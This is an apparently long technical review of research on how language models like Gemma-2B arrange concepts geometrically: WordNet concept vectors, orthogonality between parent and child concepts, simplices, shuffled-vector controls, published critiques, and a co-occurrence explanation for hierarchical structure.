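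Park and colleagues therefore use Ledoit and Wolf's 2004 shrinkage estimator. It mixes the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix, which has the same variance in every direction, in proportions estimated from the data, and the result is invertible. Nava and Wyart point out that if the mixture contained only the identity part, the concept vector would be the plain mean. The fitted vector is thus a compromise between the mean and a full correction for how the words vary.

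Park and colleagues also tried the plain mean. It gave more widely scattered scores than the discriminant vector, both for the words used in the fit and for held-out words. They still describe the two vectors as similar, and they use the mean in place of the discriminant vector in their mathematical analysis of the method.

### Do held-out words score as predicted?

For the first test, Park and colleagues split each synset's list at random, fit the concept vector to 70% of the words and then score the remaining 30%. The score of a word $y$ is

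$$\frac{g(y)^\top \bar\ell_w}{\lVert \bar\ell_w \rVert_2^2}$$

which the theory says should be 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for words that don't. They calculate it for the training words, the held-out words and a random sample of the vocabulary.

Only the held-out words test the theory. The estimator sets the vector's length so that the training words average exactly 1, and centring makes the vocabulary as a whole average 0. The held-out words averaged close to 1 for most of the noun synsets, and the results for the verbs were similar.

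The control shows why the split between training and held-out words is needed. Park and colleagues randomly reassigned the unembedding vectors to tokens and repeated the procedure, so the words on the "animal" list now had arbitrary vectors. The training words must still average 1, because with so many dimensions one can fit a vector to practically any list, but the held-out words fell to about 0. The real vectors for words under a synset therefore have something in common that extends to words not used in the fit.

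This is good evidence that the concept vectors pick up meaning, but the split probably makes it look stronger than it is. Park and colleagues describe splitting lists of words into training and held-out sets, and the lists include several forms of each word. If "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs" are all listed and "Dogs" is held out, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set. The model presumably has similar vectors for all four, so "Dogs" would score well even if the concept vector captured nothing common to animals. The shuffled control can't reveal this, because shuffling separates "dog" from "dogs" as thoroughly as from "wolf". Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split would be a simple fix. The held-out scores would probably fall somewhat, but it would be surprising if they fell to zero, because words with related meanings also tend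 to have similar vectors.

The result also concerns averages, whereas Theorem 4 concerns every token. If a concept vector has length 5, the concept's members average five standard deviations above the typical token. If the other tokens' scores are roughly normally distributed, about 0.6% of them will be more than halfway to the members' average. In a vocabulary of 256,000, that is about 1,600 tokens, possibly more than the concept has members. A vector can therefore summarise a concept's members well but still be a poor test of whether a given word is one of them.

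### Does adding a parent contrast leave its children alone?

In the second test, Park and colleagues check whether the vectors change the model's output as predicted. They take a contrast between two concepts, such as animal minus plant, scale it to length one and add it to a context vector. This should make animal words more likely relative to plant words without changing how likely mammal words are relative to reptile words. They report the change in log-odds, averaged over all pairs of words from the two lists, for three parent contrasts and a child contrast under each. The figures after ± are standard deviations across pairs.

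| Parent contrast | Change in parent log-odds | Child contrast | Change in child log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The parent effects are very large. A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170, and a change of 14.42 multiplies the odds of a contestant over a scientist by about 1.8 million. By comparison, the average effects on the children are close to zero.

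However, no text is involved. Adding a vector $\bar\ell_W$ to any context changes the log-odds of $y_1$ against $y_0$ by

$$\bar\ell_W^\top (g(y_1) - g(y_0))$$

and the context has dropped out of the expression. One can therefore fill in the whole table from the unembedding matrix and the word lists, without giving the model a single sentence. *When Language Representations Interact* describes its own additive interventions as a diagnostic of effects on logits, which seems the right description here too. Whether the model would go on to write sensible sentences about animals is a separate question.

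Park and colleagues also held out no words for the table. They fitted the vectors to all the words on each list and then averaged over those same words. This matters a great deal in 2,048 dimensions, as a rough calculation with random lists shows. Whitened vectors have a squared length of around 2,048, and random ones are nearly perpendicular, so the mean of $n$ of them has a squared length of about $2048/n$. The difference between the means of two random lists of $n$ tokens therefore has a length of about $\sqrt{4096/n}$. If we use the means as concept vectors, this length is also the average change in log-odds between the two lists, which is about 9 for lists of 50 tokens and about 3 for lists of 500.

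Random lists would also give the near-zero effect on children. Every word contributes equally to the mean of its list, so all the words on the list have roughly the same expected score along that mean, and two sub-lists should hardly differ. The discriminant method tends to reduce the difference further, because it looks for a vector that gives the listed words similar scores. If all the animal words have similar scores, then so do the mammals and reptiles.

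The parent column still provides some information. Every list has at least 50 words, so 14.42 is larger than expected by chance under this calculation, and the plant and animal lists are probably long enough that 5.13 is too. The child column is much weaker evidence. It would be worth repeating the calculation with held-out words.

The vectors leave the odds between child concepts unchanged only on average. Definition 3 requires the odds between any mammal and any reptile to stay the same when the plant-to-animal vector is added, but the change in log-odds for individual pairs has a standard deviation of 1.22. A shift of that size multiplies or divides the odds by 3.4. For comparison, the standard deviation would be about 1.41 for pairs of tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary, after adding a vector of length one in any direction. For crystal to food, the standard deviation is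 slightly larger than for random tokens. These side effects are small next to the parent effects, which is roughly what Park and colleagues expected of approximate vectors.

### What the labels decide

All of these results depend on choices about the word lists. The most restrictive choice is to use only single-token words, since a word made of several tokens has no unembedding vector of its own. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) finds that most language models have single tokens for fewer than 1% of the entries in the Open Multilingual Wordnet, which extends WordNet to other languages. The proportion must be higher for English, but the single-token words are still the common ones.

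Averaging the tokens of a longer word isn't a good solution. For example, Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit". WordNet has a synset for "ad" meaning an advertisement, and "mit" is Polish for "myth", so their average wouldn't represent the word or its meaning.

The choice of parent for each child also matters, because the test for a right angle between a parent and the child–parent difference depends on it. WordNet puts "dog" under both "canine" and "domestic animal", and neither is obviously better. Nava and Wyart chose the parent that gave the longest path from the root of the hierarchy. They also excluded words with more than one sense among their candidates, whereas Park and colleagues' lists keep ambiguous words such as "seal" and "crane".

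The best-known pictures of this geometry are scatter plots in which animal words gather along one axis, and mammals, birds and fish gather at the corners of a triangle. Park and colleagues took the labels for these plots from lists of animal and plant words that they had ChatGPT-4 write and then inspected by hand. They didn't use WordNet's labels because they found its divisions of the animal kingdom unintuitive, with "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate" where most people would expect "fish" or "insect". They divided the animals into mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects, and added plural and capitalized forms as before.

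Park and colleagues fitted the vectors in these plots to all the listed words, so the neat clusters around the predicted points partly reflect the fit. The lists are also tidier than WordNet's, which is fine for an illustration, and few people would dispute which words are mammals, but the plots therefore show the theorems in a favourable case. The held-out test on 593 noun synsets is better evidence because it uses words left out of the fitting and includes all of WordNet's oddities.

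### Does the result hold in other models?

Park and colleagues repeated the noun analysis on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B and report largely similar findings. Only a little over 400 noun synsets had enough words, probably because LLaMA-3's vocabulary is about half the size of Gemma's. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to Gemma, although both models were trained on mostly the same kind of text and both analyses used word lists from the WordNet hierarchy.

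Nava and Wyart later reproduced the basic finding on the original model, Gemma-2B. They again fitted on 70% of each synset's tokens, and the held-out words scored higher than random or shuffled ones. They also found the pattern, with more scatter, in artificial word vectors they built from a simple formula for how often words appear near each other, so producing it doesn't require a language model.

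Nobody appears to have published a full rerun on a model newer than LLaMA-3-8B, which Meta released in April 2024. The procedure would be easy to repeat on any open model, because it needs only the unembedding matrix and a set of word lists. In a 2026 paper, Park and colleagues moved on to other ways of probing and steering, though their experiments still concern the softmax layer. It is therefore unknown whether held-out scores would cluster more tightly in larger, newer models or spread about as widely within a category as they did in Gemma-2B.

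## Would arbitrary labels give the same right angles and simplices?

Arbitrary labels would mostly give the same right angles and simplices. If one word list (the parent) contains another (the child), the parent's vector tends to be at right angles to the difference between the two lists' vectors, whatever the words mean. Almost any small set of lists also produces a simplex. The similarity between siblings such as mammal and bird does reflect meaning. So, less clearly, do right angles that persist when researchers fit parent and child to separate samples of words.

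### The right-angle test and its controls

Park and colleagues test the parent–child statement of Theorem 8 across the whole WordNet noun hierarchy. They subtract each parent's vector from its child's and compute the cosine between this difference and the parent's vector. The theorem predicts a cosine of zero, and the measured values are close to that.

This result is weak evidence by itself, because two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, with a cosine whose standard deviation is about 0.022. Park and colleagues therefore add several controls. They replace the true parent with a randomly chosen concept, and they repeat the test after shuffling the vectors among the words. They also fit each concept to its own random 70% of the listed words. With full lists, every word used to fit the child is also used to fit the parent, a property they call set inclusion. With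 separate samples, the parent's fit no longer includes all of the child's words.

| Vectors | Parent | Words used | Reported cosine | Expected if no two words are similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | True | All | Near 0 | 0 |
| Real | Random | All | Far from 0 | −0.71 |
| Shuffled | True | All | Near 0 | 0 |
| Real | True | Separate 70% samples | Near 0 | −0.24 |
| Shuffled | True | Separate 70% samples | About −0.2 | −0.24 |

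The last column is not from the paper. It was calculated by assuming that all word vectors have the same length and are at exact right angles to one another, and by using the mean of each list's word vectors as the concept vector. The random parent's vector is as long as the child's, and in the rows with separate samples the child has half as many words as the parent. The real vectors clearly differ from this baseline without meaning only in the fourth row.

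### What a random parent can show

Suppose a child's vector $c$ and a randomly chosen parent's vector $r$ are orthogonal and both have length $L$. Then

$$\cos(r,\, c-r) = \frac{r \cdot c - \lVert r \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert\,\lVert c-r \rVert} = \frac{-L^2}{L \cdot \sqrt{2}L} \approx -0.71$$

If all the vectors were nearly orthogonal to each other, the test would give −0.71. It gives zero only when the dot product of child and parent equals the parent's squared length, which means that the child's vector is the parent's vector plus a vector orthogonal to it.

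The control therefore rules out the simplest objection, that the right angles appear because most vectors in a large space are orthogonal. It shows that a child is more closely related to its true parent than to a random concept. But it can't show why, because the parent's list contains the child's words, so the two vectors would be related even if the words had no meaning.

Differences in length complicate the test further. If the child's vector is $m$ times as long as an unrelated parent's, the cosine is $-1/\sqrt{1+m^2}$, which is −0.32 for $m=3$ and −0.10 for $m=10$. Very general concepts tend to have short vectors, because averaging over many words cancels most of what is peculiar to each. An unrelated child and a very general parent could therefore still give a cosine fairly close to 0. The ratio $c \cdot p / \lVert p \rVert^2$, where $c$ is the child's vector and $p$ is the parent's,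 would be easier to interpret, because it should be 1 if the theorem holds and is 0 for orthogonal vectors of any length.

### Nested lists make right angles

The shuffled vectors also give cosines near zero when the fits use all the words. Park and colleagues acknowledge that set inclusion causes this and explain it in an appendix. The basic reason takes one line of algebra. Suppose the parent's $N$ words split into several child lists that don't overlap, that the $i$th list has $n_i$ words with mean vector $\mu_i$, and that $\mu$ is the mean for the parent. Then $\mu$ is the weighted average of the children's means, and so

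$$\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,(\mu_i - \mu)\cdot\mu = (\mu - \mu)\cdot\mu = 0$$

The average dot product between the parent and the child–parent differences is therefore zero for any vectors, regardless of what they mean, whether they are whitened, or how many dimensions they have.

The angle for an individual child can still be far from 90 degrees. Suppose the only animals are "dog" at (2, 0) and "robin" at (1, 1), so the animal mean is (1.5, 0.5). The differences from this mean are (0.5, −0.5) for the dog and (−0.5, 0.5) for the robin, and their cosines with the mean are 0.45 and −0.45, which average to zero. In thousands of dimensions, however, meaningless vectors are nearly orthogonal to one another, and every child's cosine is close to zero. If the parent contains $N$ words whose vectors each have squared length $s$, the child's mean has a dot product of about $s/N$ with the parent's mean.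 The parent's mean also has a squared length of about $s/N$, so the difference between the two means is nearly orthogonal to the parent's mean.

WordNet fits this description only approximately. Some words belong to the parent but to none of its large children, though one can treat these words as an extra child. Ambiguous words that belong to two children make the identity slightly inexact, and the discriminant vectors in the experiment are not plain means. The shuffled result suggests that these departures have little effect. So the near-zero cosines on full lists are not evidence about how the model arranges meanings, and Park and colleagues base their argument on the separate samples.

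### Separate samples

When Park and colleagues fit each concept to its own 70% of the words, the real vectors stay close to right angles, while the cosine for the shuffled ones falls to about −0.2. They call a cosine of that size highly nontrivial in a high-dimensional space. At about nine standard deviations from zero, it is not chance, but it arises simply because the parent's sample contains only about 70% of the words in the child's sample, so the child's vector contains only about 70% of the parent's.

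The same assumptions as in the table give a formula for the size of the effect. If each fit uses a fraction $q$ of the words and the parent has $\rho$ times as many words as the child, then, using expected values for the overlap,

$$\cos(p,\, c-p) \approx -\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\rho + 1 - 2q}}$$

With $q = 0.7$, this value is −0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as the child, −0.19 when it has three times as many, and −0.10 when it has ten times as many. With $q = 1$ it is zero, as it is for the full lists. Park and colleagues also plot the statement in Theorem 8 about chains, which concerns successive differences such as animal minus organism and mammal minus animal. For a chain in which each list has half as many words as the one above, the same approach gives about −0.27.

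The values for the real vectors do not fall, which is the interesting result. When "wolf" is missing from the parent's sample, "fox" and "bear" are presumably similar enough to make up for it, but shuffled vectors have no such substitutes.

However, this takes only a little similarity. Suppose a parent with 500 words has a child with 250, and all 500 words share a common part with a squared length of 50, about 2.4% of the average squared length of a whitened vector. The expected cosine then moves from −0.24 to about −0.08, and a larger common part moves it closer to zero.

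The common part doesn't have to involve the child either. If all animal words had something in common but mammals were no more similar to one another than to birds or fish, the vector for mammal would behave like the vector for a random half of the animal words, and it would pass the test just as easily. The separate samples therefore confirm that the parent's words resemble each other, which the held-out scores had already shown. They provide little evidence that the model represents mammals as a distinct group within the animals.

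A stricter control would shuffle vectors only among words under the same parent. For example, "dog" might get the vector for "trout" but not for "teapot". The calculation above suggests that the right angles would remain after this shuffle too. If so, the test can't detect the level of the hierarchy it is meant to test.

### Emotions, nonsense and untrained vectors

The best-known criticism of this work began as *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a short post reporting the results of running the original code on other word lists. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a longer version listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, concludes that the right angles and polytopes are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" and also appear in settings where they should not.

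The critics had ChatGPT write word lists for six emotions (joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust) and for five nonsense categories of around 100 unrelated words each. "Random 1", for example, begins with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". Both sets produced scatter plots like the original ones for animals, and the nonsense categories formed a simplex. For the longer version, they also kept the animal lists but replaced Gemma's trained unembedding matrix with a random one, and again found right angles and polytopes.

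The nonsense lists show convincingly that the scatter plots prove very little. As with the random lists in the intervention test, the fit alone separates the listed words from the rest. If 100 random tokens are treated as a category, they score about 4.5 on average along their own mean, while a 101st random token would score about zero. Held-out words would have distinguished animals from nonsense, but neither the original scatter plots nor the critics' versions used them.

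ChatGPT's nonsense categories aren't completely random. Nearly all the sample words are concrete nouns, and "penguin" and "tiger" appear in different categories although both are animals. One reader of the critique instead drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary and still got simplices, though the points were closer to the centre than they were for animals. The untrained matrix is a cleaner test because it removes meaning completely, and its result agrees with what Park and colleagues found when they shuffled the vectors and used the full lists.

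The emotion lists are weaker evidence. Theorem 4 predicts that any word not on the sadness list, such as "bliss" or "teapot", should score zero on the sadness vector. Joy words did score around zero, which surprised the critics, who expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions because they are opposites. The theory represents this opposition by the contrast joy minus sadness. Adding this vector to a context makes joy words more likely relative to sadness words, and subtracting it does the reverse, so the critics' worry that one could no longer steer a model both ways seems mistaken.

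Their plot also can't show the angle between joy and sadness, because it projects words onto the plane spanned by the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general. One of the original authors later fitted vectors for both joy and sadness to the critics' lists. The cosine between these two vectors was about 0.22. The cosine between the sadness vector and the difference vector, sadness minus joy, was about 0.68, so those two are far from perpendicular.

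A positive cosine between opposites is not very surprising. After "When she read the letter, she was overcome with", both "joy" and "grief" are plausible. Similar vectors can help a model raise the scores of both words in the same contexts.

### Which version did the critics test?

The short critique responded to a paper that won first prize at an interpretability workshop in July 2024. The criticism was fair when it appeared, and one of the paper's authors agreed that the experiments had too few baselines. The critique led the group to improve the paper, and the revised version has all the controls in the table above.

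The longer critique is harder to defend on this point. It calls the right-angle result Theorem 8, but in Park and colleagues' workshop talk that result was Theorem 6, and Theorem 8 was about simplices. The critics must therefore have worked at least partly from the revised text, although they still cite the polytope plot by its old number. Yet they do not discuss the shuffled vectors or the separate samples. Those controls support the critics' main point about full lists, but they also provide the evidence against the claim that the results are entirely trivial.

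### Does whitening make everything orthogonal?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also argues theoretically that in a space with at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors orthogonal, and any invented hierarchy will then satisfy Theorem 8. Its example has six tokens, the letters a to f. It calls a, b and c "bleggs" and the other three "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip".

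They represent blegg by the sum of the vectors for a, b and c, and lant by the vector for a alone, and they say that the first three statements of the theorem hold. The first one doesn't. If each token's vector has length one, then

$$(a+b+c)\cdot\big(a - (a+b+c)\big) = 1 - 3 = -2$$

and the cosine is about −0.82. The statements about two children, such as lant and nant, do hold.

Replacing the sum with the mean $(a+b+c)/3$ easily repairs the error. The mean's dot product with $a$ and its squared length are both ⅓, so the first statement holds as well. The mean also has the length that Park and colleagues' definition requires, whereas the sum is three times too long. The corrected example supports the critics' point well, because bleggs and lants are meaningless categories that satisfy the theorem perfectly.

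Real models such as Gemma-2B have far more tokens than dimensions, so the token vectors can't all be orthogonal. For these models, the critics point out that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, with typical cosines of about $1/\sqrt{2048}$. They argue that made-up hierarchies should therefore satisfy Theorem 8 up to errors of about that size, and that a result would be interesting only if it were clearly closer to zero.

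Trained vectors are not random, but whitening provides a similar guarantee for any vocabulary. It makes the covariance matrix the identity, and it follows that the mean squared dot product over all pairs of tokens is exactly 2,048:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(y)\cdot g(y'))^2\big] = \operatorname{tr}\big(\mathrm{Cov}(g)^2\big) = 2048$$

A typical dot product between two tokens is about 45, only 2.2% of the average squared length, regardless of the training data or architecture.

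But that average covers some 33 billion pairs, nearly all of them unrelated, like "teapot" and "Tuesday". Whitening does not force "dog" and "wolf" to be orthogonal, because similar pairs are a small fraction of the total and hardly affect the average. The critics are right that unrelated concepts will look orthogonal under this inner product whatever the model has learned, but it doesn't follow that related concepts will too.

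Their threshold for an interesting result also seems misplaced. Nobody could expect vectors fitted to a few dozen words to meet at right angles more exactly than random vectors do, and even if they did, that would not show where the right angles came from. Comparisons with shuffled vectors are more useful because they show how the same procedure behaves when the words have no meaning.

### Simplices from random points

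The critics' argument about polytopes concerns the convex hull of a set of points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. For three points, this is a filled triangle. If there are fewer points than dimensions, the hull is flat and has no volume in the full space, so another random vector will almost certainly lie outside it. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* cites a theorem of Bárány and Füredi to show that even with more points than dimensions, a random vector is unlikely to fall inside the hull unless there are more than $10^{300}$ categories.

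This explains why each category's vector forms a corner, but it does not prove that the vectors form a simplex. Each corner of a square lies outside the convex hull of the other three, yet the four corners span only two dimensions, while a simplex with four corners spans three. However, $k$ random points span $k-1$ dimensions with probability one, as long as $k$ is at most 2,049. Six random vectors therefore form a simplex, as do the vectors for mammal, bird, fish, reptile, amphibian and insect.

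Every categorical concept has a polytope by definition, but the prediction that each category's words project to a separate corner could be wrong. A scatter plot of held-out words would test it.

The edge lengths of a simplex could also help distinguish meaningful categories from arbitrary ones. Meaningless lists of equal size give vectors of about equal length at about right angles, so the edges of their simplex are all about equal. If the vectors for two categories have a cosine of 0.5, the edge between them is about 29% shorter than for orthogonal vectors of the same length. A simplex in which mammals were closer to reptiles than to insects would be better evidence that the categories are meaningful than a perfectly regular one.

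### What whitening contributes

Theorem 8 requires a causal inner product, so it does not predict right angles under the ordinary Euclidean one. The critics' argument is weaker there too, because it relies on whitening as well as high dimension. Without whitening, the effective number of dimensions can be much smaller. If 100 directions carried half of the vocabulary's variance and the other 1,948 carried the rest, typical cosines between tokens would be roughly 0.05, as large as in a space with about 380 dimensions. Whitening spreads the variance evenly, which makes the average pair of tokens as close to orthogonal as possible. The critics suggest that researchers might instead use a transformation with a covariance matrix learned from data.

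The identity for class means holds under any inner product, so for plain means of full lists the dot products would still average zero without whitening. If the right angles failed without whitening, either the dot products for individual children would have to lie further above and below zero, or the discriminant vectors would have to differ more from the means when the variance is uneven. In the second case, the failure would come mostly from the estimator. Shuffled vectors without whitening would be a useful control. If they failed in the same way as the real ones, the failure would not be evidence about how the model represents a hierarchy.

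### Similar siblings are better evidence

Park and colleagues also compare three heatmaps of the noun concepts. The first shows how close each pair is in WordNet, scored as $1/(1+d)$ for a pair $d$ links apart, so a parent and child score ½ and two siblings score ⅓. The second shows the cosine between the two concept vectors and has much the same pattern. In the third, made from shuffled vectors, parents still resemble their children and grandchildren, but siblings are nearly orthogonal.

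Set inclusion explains what remains after shuffling. For meaningless vectors, the cosine between a parent with $N$ words and a child with $n$ of them is about $\sqrt{n/N}$, which is 0.71 when the child has half the parent's words and 0.32 when it has a tenth. Siblings share few words, and if two lists of 100 words have five ambiguous words in common, their expected cosine is 0.05. Shuffling keeps this overlap, so the control already accounts for it.

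Any substantial similarity between siblings must therefore come from the vectors of different words, such as "dog" and "robin". Neither the fitting procedure nor whitening would make mammal and bird similar. Having several forms of a word on the same list wouldn't either, because "dog" and "dogs" both count towards mammal.

A right angle between parent and child is less informative. If the vectors for two siblings are arrows of equal length from the same point, they form an isosceles triangle with the line between their tips. If the parent's vector is their mean, it ends at the midpoint of that line and meets it at a right angle. This holds both for siblings that are almost identical, at 10 degrees apart, and for siblings that have nothing in common, at 90 degrees apart, even though the cosine between them falls from 0.98 to 0.

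Park and colleagues describe the heatmaps' match with WordNet as clear from the picture, but a numerical measure would be better, such as the rank correlation between WordNet distance and cosine similarity, excluding every pair in which one list contains the other. It would also help to know how much of the pattern comes from broad divisions, such as people versus substances, and how much from finer ones within the animals.

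Theorem 8 doesn't imply that siblings are similar, so their similarity doesn't confirm the theorem either. It supports the older, looser idea that words with related meanings have similar vectors, and it suggests that this similarity roughly follows WordNet's tree. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* takes a position close to this. It accepts the hierarchical geometry as real but argues that it need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

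## Why do models arrange words by taxonomy at all?

The vectors for siblings such as mammal and bird resemble each other, roughly in line with WordNet's tree, and Theorem 8 doesn't explain why. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart trace the pattern to ordinary text, where words that are close in WordNet also tend to appear close together. Vectors that reflect how often words appear together will then separate the broadest branches of a taxonomy first and the finest last. The theory covers word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a single vector based on its neighbours in text, but the same pattern appears in Gemma-2B.

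### Close in WordNet, close in text

Nava and Wyart reduce English Wikipedia to the words that WordNet lists as nouns. They then count how often each pair appears within 16 places of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. Common words often meet by chance, so they compare the probability $P_{ij}$ of finding words $i$ and $j$ together with $P_i P_j$, which is what it would be if the words were unrelated:

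$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

This number is zero for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and it can't exceed 2. When it is near zero, it is close to the logarithm of $P_{ij}/(P_i P_j)$, a standard measure called pointwise mutual information.

The distance between two nouns is the number of WordNet links between them. "Flower" is one link from "plant", two from "tree" and four from "bird". Nava and Wyart sampled 5,000 pairs at each distance from zero to six and found that the average of $M$ falls roughly exponentially. The curve they fitted is

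$$f(d) = 1.967\, e^{-1.235\, d}$$

so each extra link cuts the average to about 29% of what it was. Converted back into frequencies, the curve means that a parent and child appear together about 1.8 times as often as chance predicts, siblings about 1.2 times, and words four links apart only 1.01 times.

These are averages, and the theory treats exceptions as noise. "Bee" and "flower", for example, are far apart in WordNet but surely occur together more often than most pairs at that distance. Nava and Wyart checked whether close pairs occur together often only because their nearest common ancestor tends to be a specific concept. Average co-occurrence still fell with distance when they compared only pairs whose nearest common ancestors were at the same depth.

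### Why the branches separate from coarse to fine

Training word2vec is roughly equivalent to finding vectors whose dot products match the entries of $M$. Suppose each entry depends only on the distance between two words in a taxonomy of seven words: "organism" above "plant" and "animal", "plant" above "flower" and "tree", and "animal" above "bird" and "fish". $M$ is then a 7-by-7 table with 1.97 on the diagonal, 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for siblings, and 0.01 for "flower" and "bird".

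The coordinates of the word vectors come from the eigenvectors of this table, $M$. Multiplying a list of seven numbers, one per word, by $M$ replaces each number with a weighted sum of all seven, in which closer words get larger weights. An eigenvector is a list that keeps its proportions under this multiplication, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which $M$ scales it.

A list can have positive numbers for "plant", "flower" and "tree", the same numbers with a minus sign for "animal", "bird" and "fish", and zero for "organism". After multiplication, "organism" still has zero, because it is equally far from both sides and their contributions cancel. "Flower" gets a positive number, because the words closest to it have positive numbers, and "bird" gets the same number with a minus sign. The list keeps its pattern, and for the right choice of numbers it is an eigenvector. A list with 1 for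 "flower", −1 for "tree" and zero elsewhere also keeps its pattern, because each of the other five words is equally far from "flower" and "tree".

The table below gives the four leading eigenvectors, calculated from the fitted curve.

| Eigenvalue | organism | plant | flower | tree | animal | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
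| 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.45 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

All seven words have the same sign in the first eigenvector. The second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. The remaining three, with eigenvalues 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06, contrast general words with specific ones.

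Each coordinate of a word's vector is the word's entry in one eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The second coordinate is therefore 0.64 for "flower" and −0.64 for "bird". Two-dimensional vectors would keep only the first two eigenvectors, so they would distinguish plants from animals but not flowers from trees.

The broad split has the larger eigenvalue because more words support it. Nava and Wyart prove this for balanced taxonomies of any depth by showing that the calculation for a small branch is contained in the calculation for a larger one. In the example, the flower–tree split depends on a single number, $f(0) - f(2) = 1.80$. The plant–animal split depends on the matrix

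$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.80 & 0.74 \\ 0.74 & 2.11 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has that number in its corner. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never smaller than that of such a corner, and here it is 2.71. The proof doesn't need the exponential curve. The order of the splits follows whenever $M$ depends only on distance, and if $M$ also decreases with distance, the main eigenvector for each split gives all the words in a branch the same sign.

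This theory also predicts that siblings are similar. The dot product of "flower" and "tree" is about twelve times that of "flower" and "bird", because both values come directly from the curve.

### Do real vectors show this pattern?

Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on hierarchies of 15 words from WordNet, with one word at the top and two children under each word for three levels. They sampled up to 5,000 such hierarchies under each starting noun. For each hierarchy, they compared a table of the dot products of the real vectors with a table of the values the fitted curve gives for the same 15 words.

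They did not compare eigenvectors one by one. The flower–tree and bird–fish splits have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of the two is also an eigenvector, including one that puts flowers and birds on one side and trees and fish on the other. They compared the subspaces spanned by the $k$ leading eigenvectors instead:

$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U_k^\top V_k \rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the $k$ leading eigenvectors of the two tables, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix between the bars. The result is 1 if the subspaces are identical and averages $k/15$ for a random subspace. Adding up the excess over $k/15$ for every $k$ from 1 to 15 gives a score of 7 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one.

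Nava and Wyart computed word2vec vectors directly from the Wikipedia counts. These vectors and Gemma-2B's whitened unembedding vectors both scored well above a baseline in which vectors were randomly reassigned to words across the whole vocabulary. The result also held when Nava and Wyart centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them, so it is more robust than Park and colleagues' right angles, which disappeared without whitening.

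A stricter baseline shuffled the 15 vectors only among the 15 words of the same hierarchy. This preserves what the words have in common but scrambles their places in the taxonomy, and the real vectors still did better. The cosine test for parents and children has no such control, so the spectral result is better evidence that Gemma's vectors reflect positions within a hierarchy. But it doesn't test the finest levels separately, because the shuffle mixes plants with animals as thoroughly as it mixes flowers with trees.

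The test is also selective. Nava and Wyart kept 11,735 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary and that they could match to one meaning, which excludes the many words whose meaning depends on context. Only 21 nouns had enough suitable words below them to build the 15-word hierarchies. For seven-word hierarchies, 144 nouns did, and the real vectors beat the stricter baseline for most of them. Real taxonomies are lopsided, with many children under some concepts and one under others. The theorems don't cover these taxonomies, because the cancellation in the example requires the two branches to have the same shape.

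### What is left of the functional account?

Nava and Wyart also ran the parent–child cosine test on artificial vectors whose dot products follow the fitted curve. The cosines were close to zero, and replacing the true parent with a random one moved them well away from zero, as in Gemma. With the true parent they were not exactly zero, even though these vectors contain no noise. In the seven-word example, with plain averages as concept vectors, the cosine between the animal vector and the bird vector minus the animal vector is about −0.04. It is below zero because the animal list includes the word "animal" itself, which resembles the rest of the list more than "bird" does.

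This is weaker support for the co-occurrence theory than it might seem. Slight similarity among a parent's words is enough to pass the cosine test, so many other theories would pass it too. The artificial vectors also get their hierarchy from WordNet, because the curve is a function of WordNet distances and only its rate of decay comes from Wikipedia. Running the cosine test on the word2vec vectors, which come from real counts, would test the theory more directly.

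The experiment supports Nava and Wyart's conclusion that near-right angles need not indicate a mechanism built for hierarchy. Their closing claim, that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it", is stronger and harder to establish for a language model. Gemma learned its vectors by predicting the next token, and word statistics shape those vectors only because they help with prediction. Similar vectors for animal words, for example, make it easier to raise the scores of all those words in the same contexts. In this case, the statistical and functional explanations may describe the same process.

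Much of Park and colleagues' account survives because their theorems are not about how training produces concept vectors. Adding the plant-to-animal vector to a context changes the scores by the same amount wherever the vector came from. But researchers can no longer infer from approximate right angles that there are exact concept vectors which the model has learned imperfectly. To find out whether a model relies on this geometry, they would have to disrupt it and see whether predictions that depend on categories get worse.

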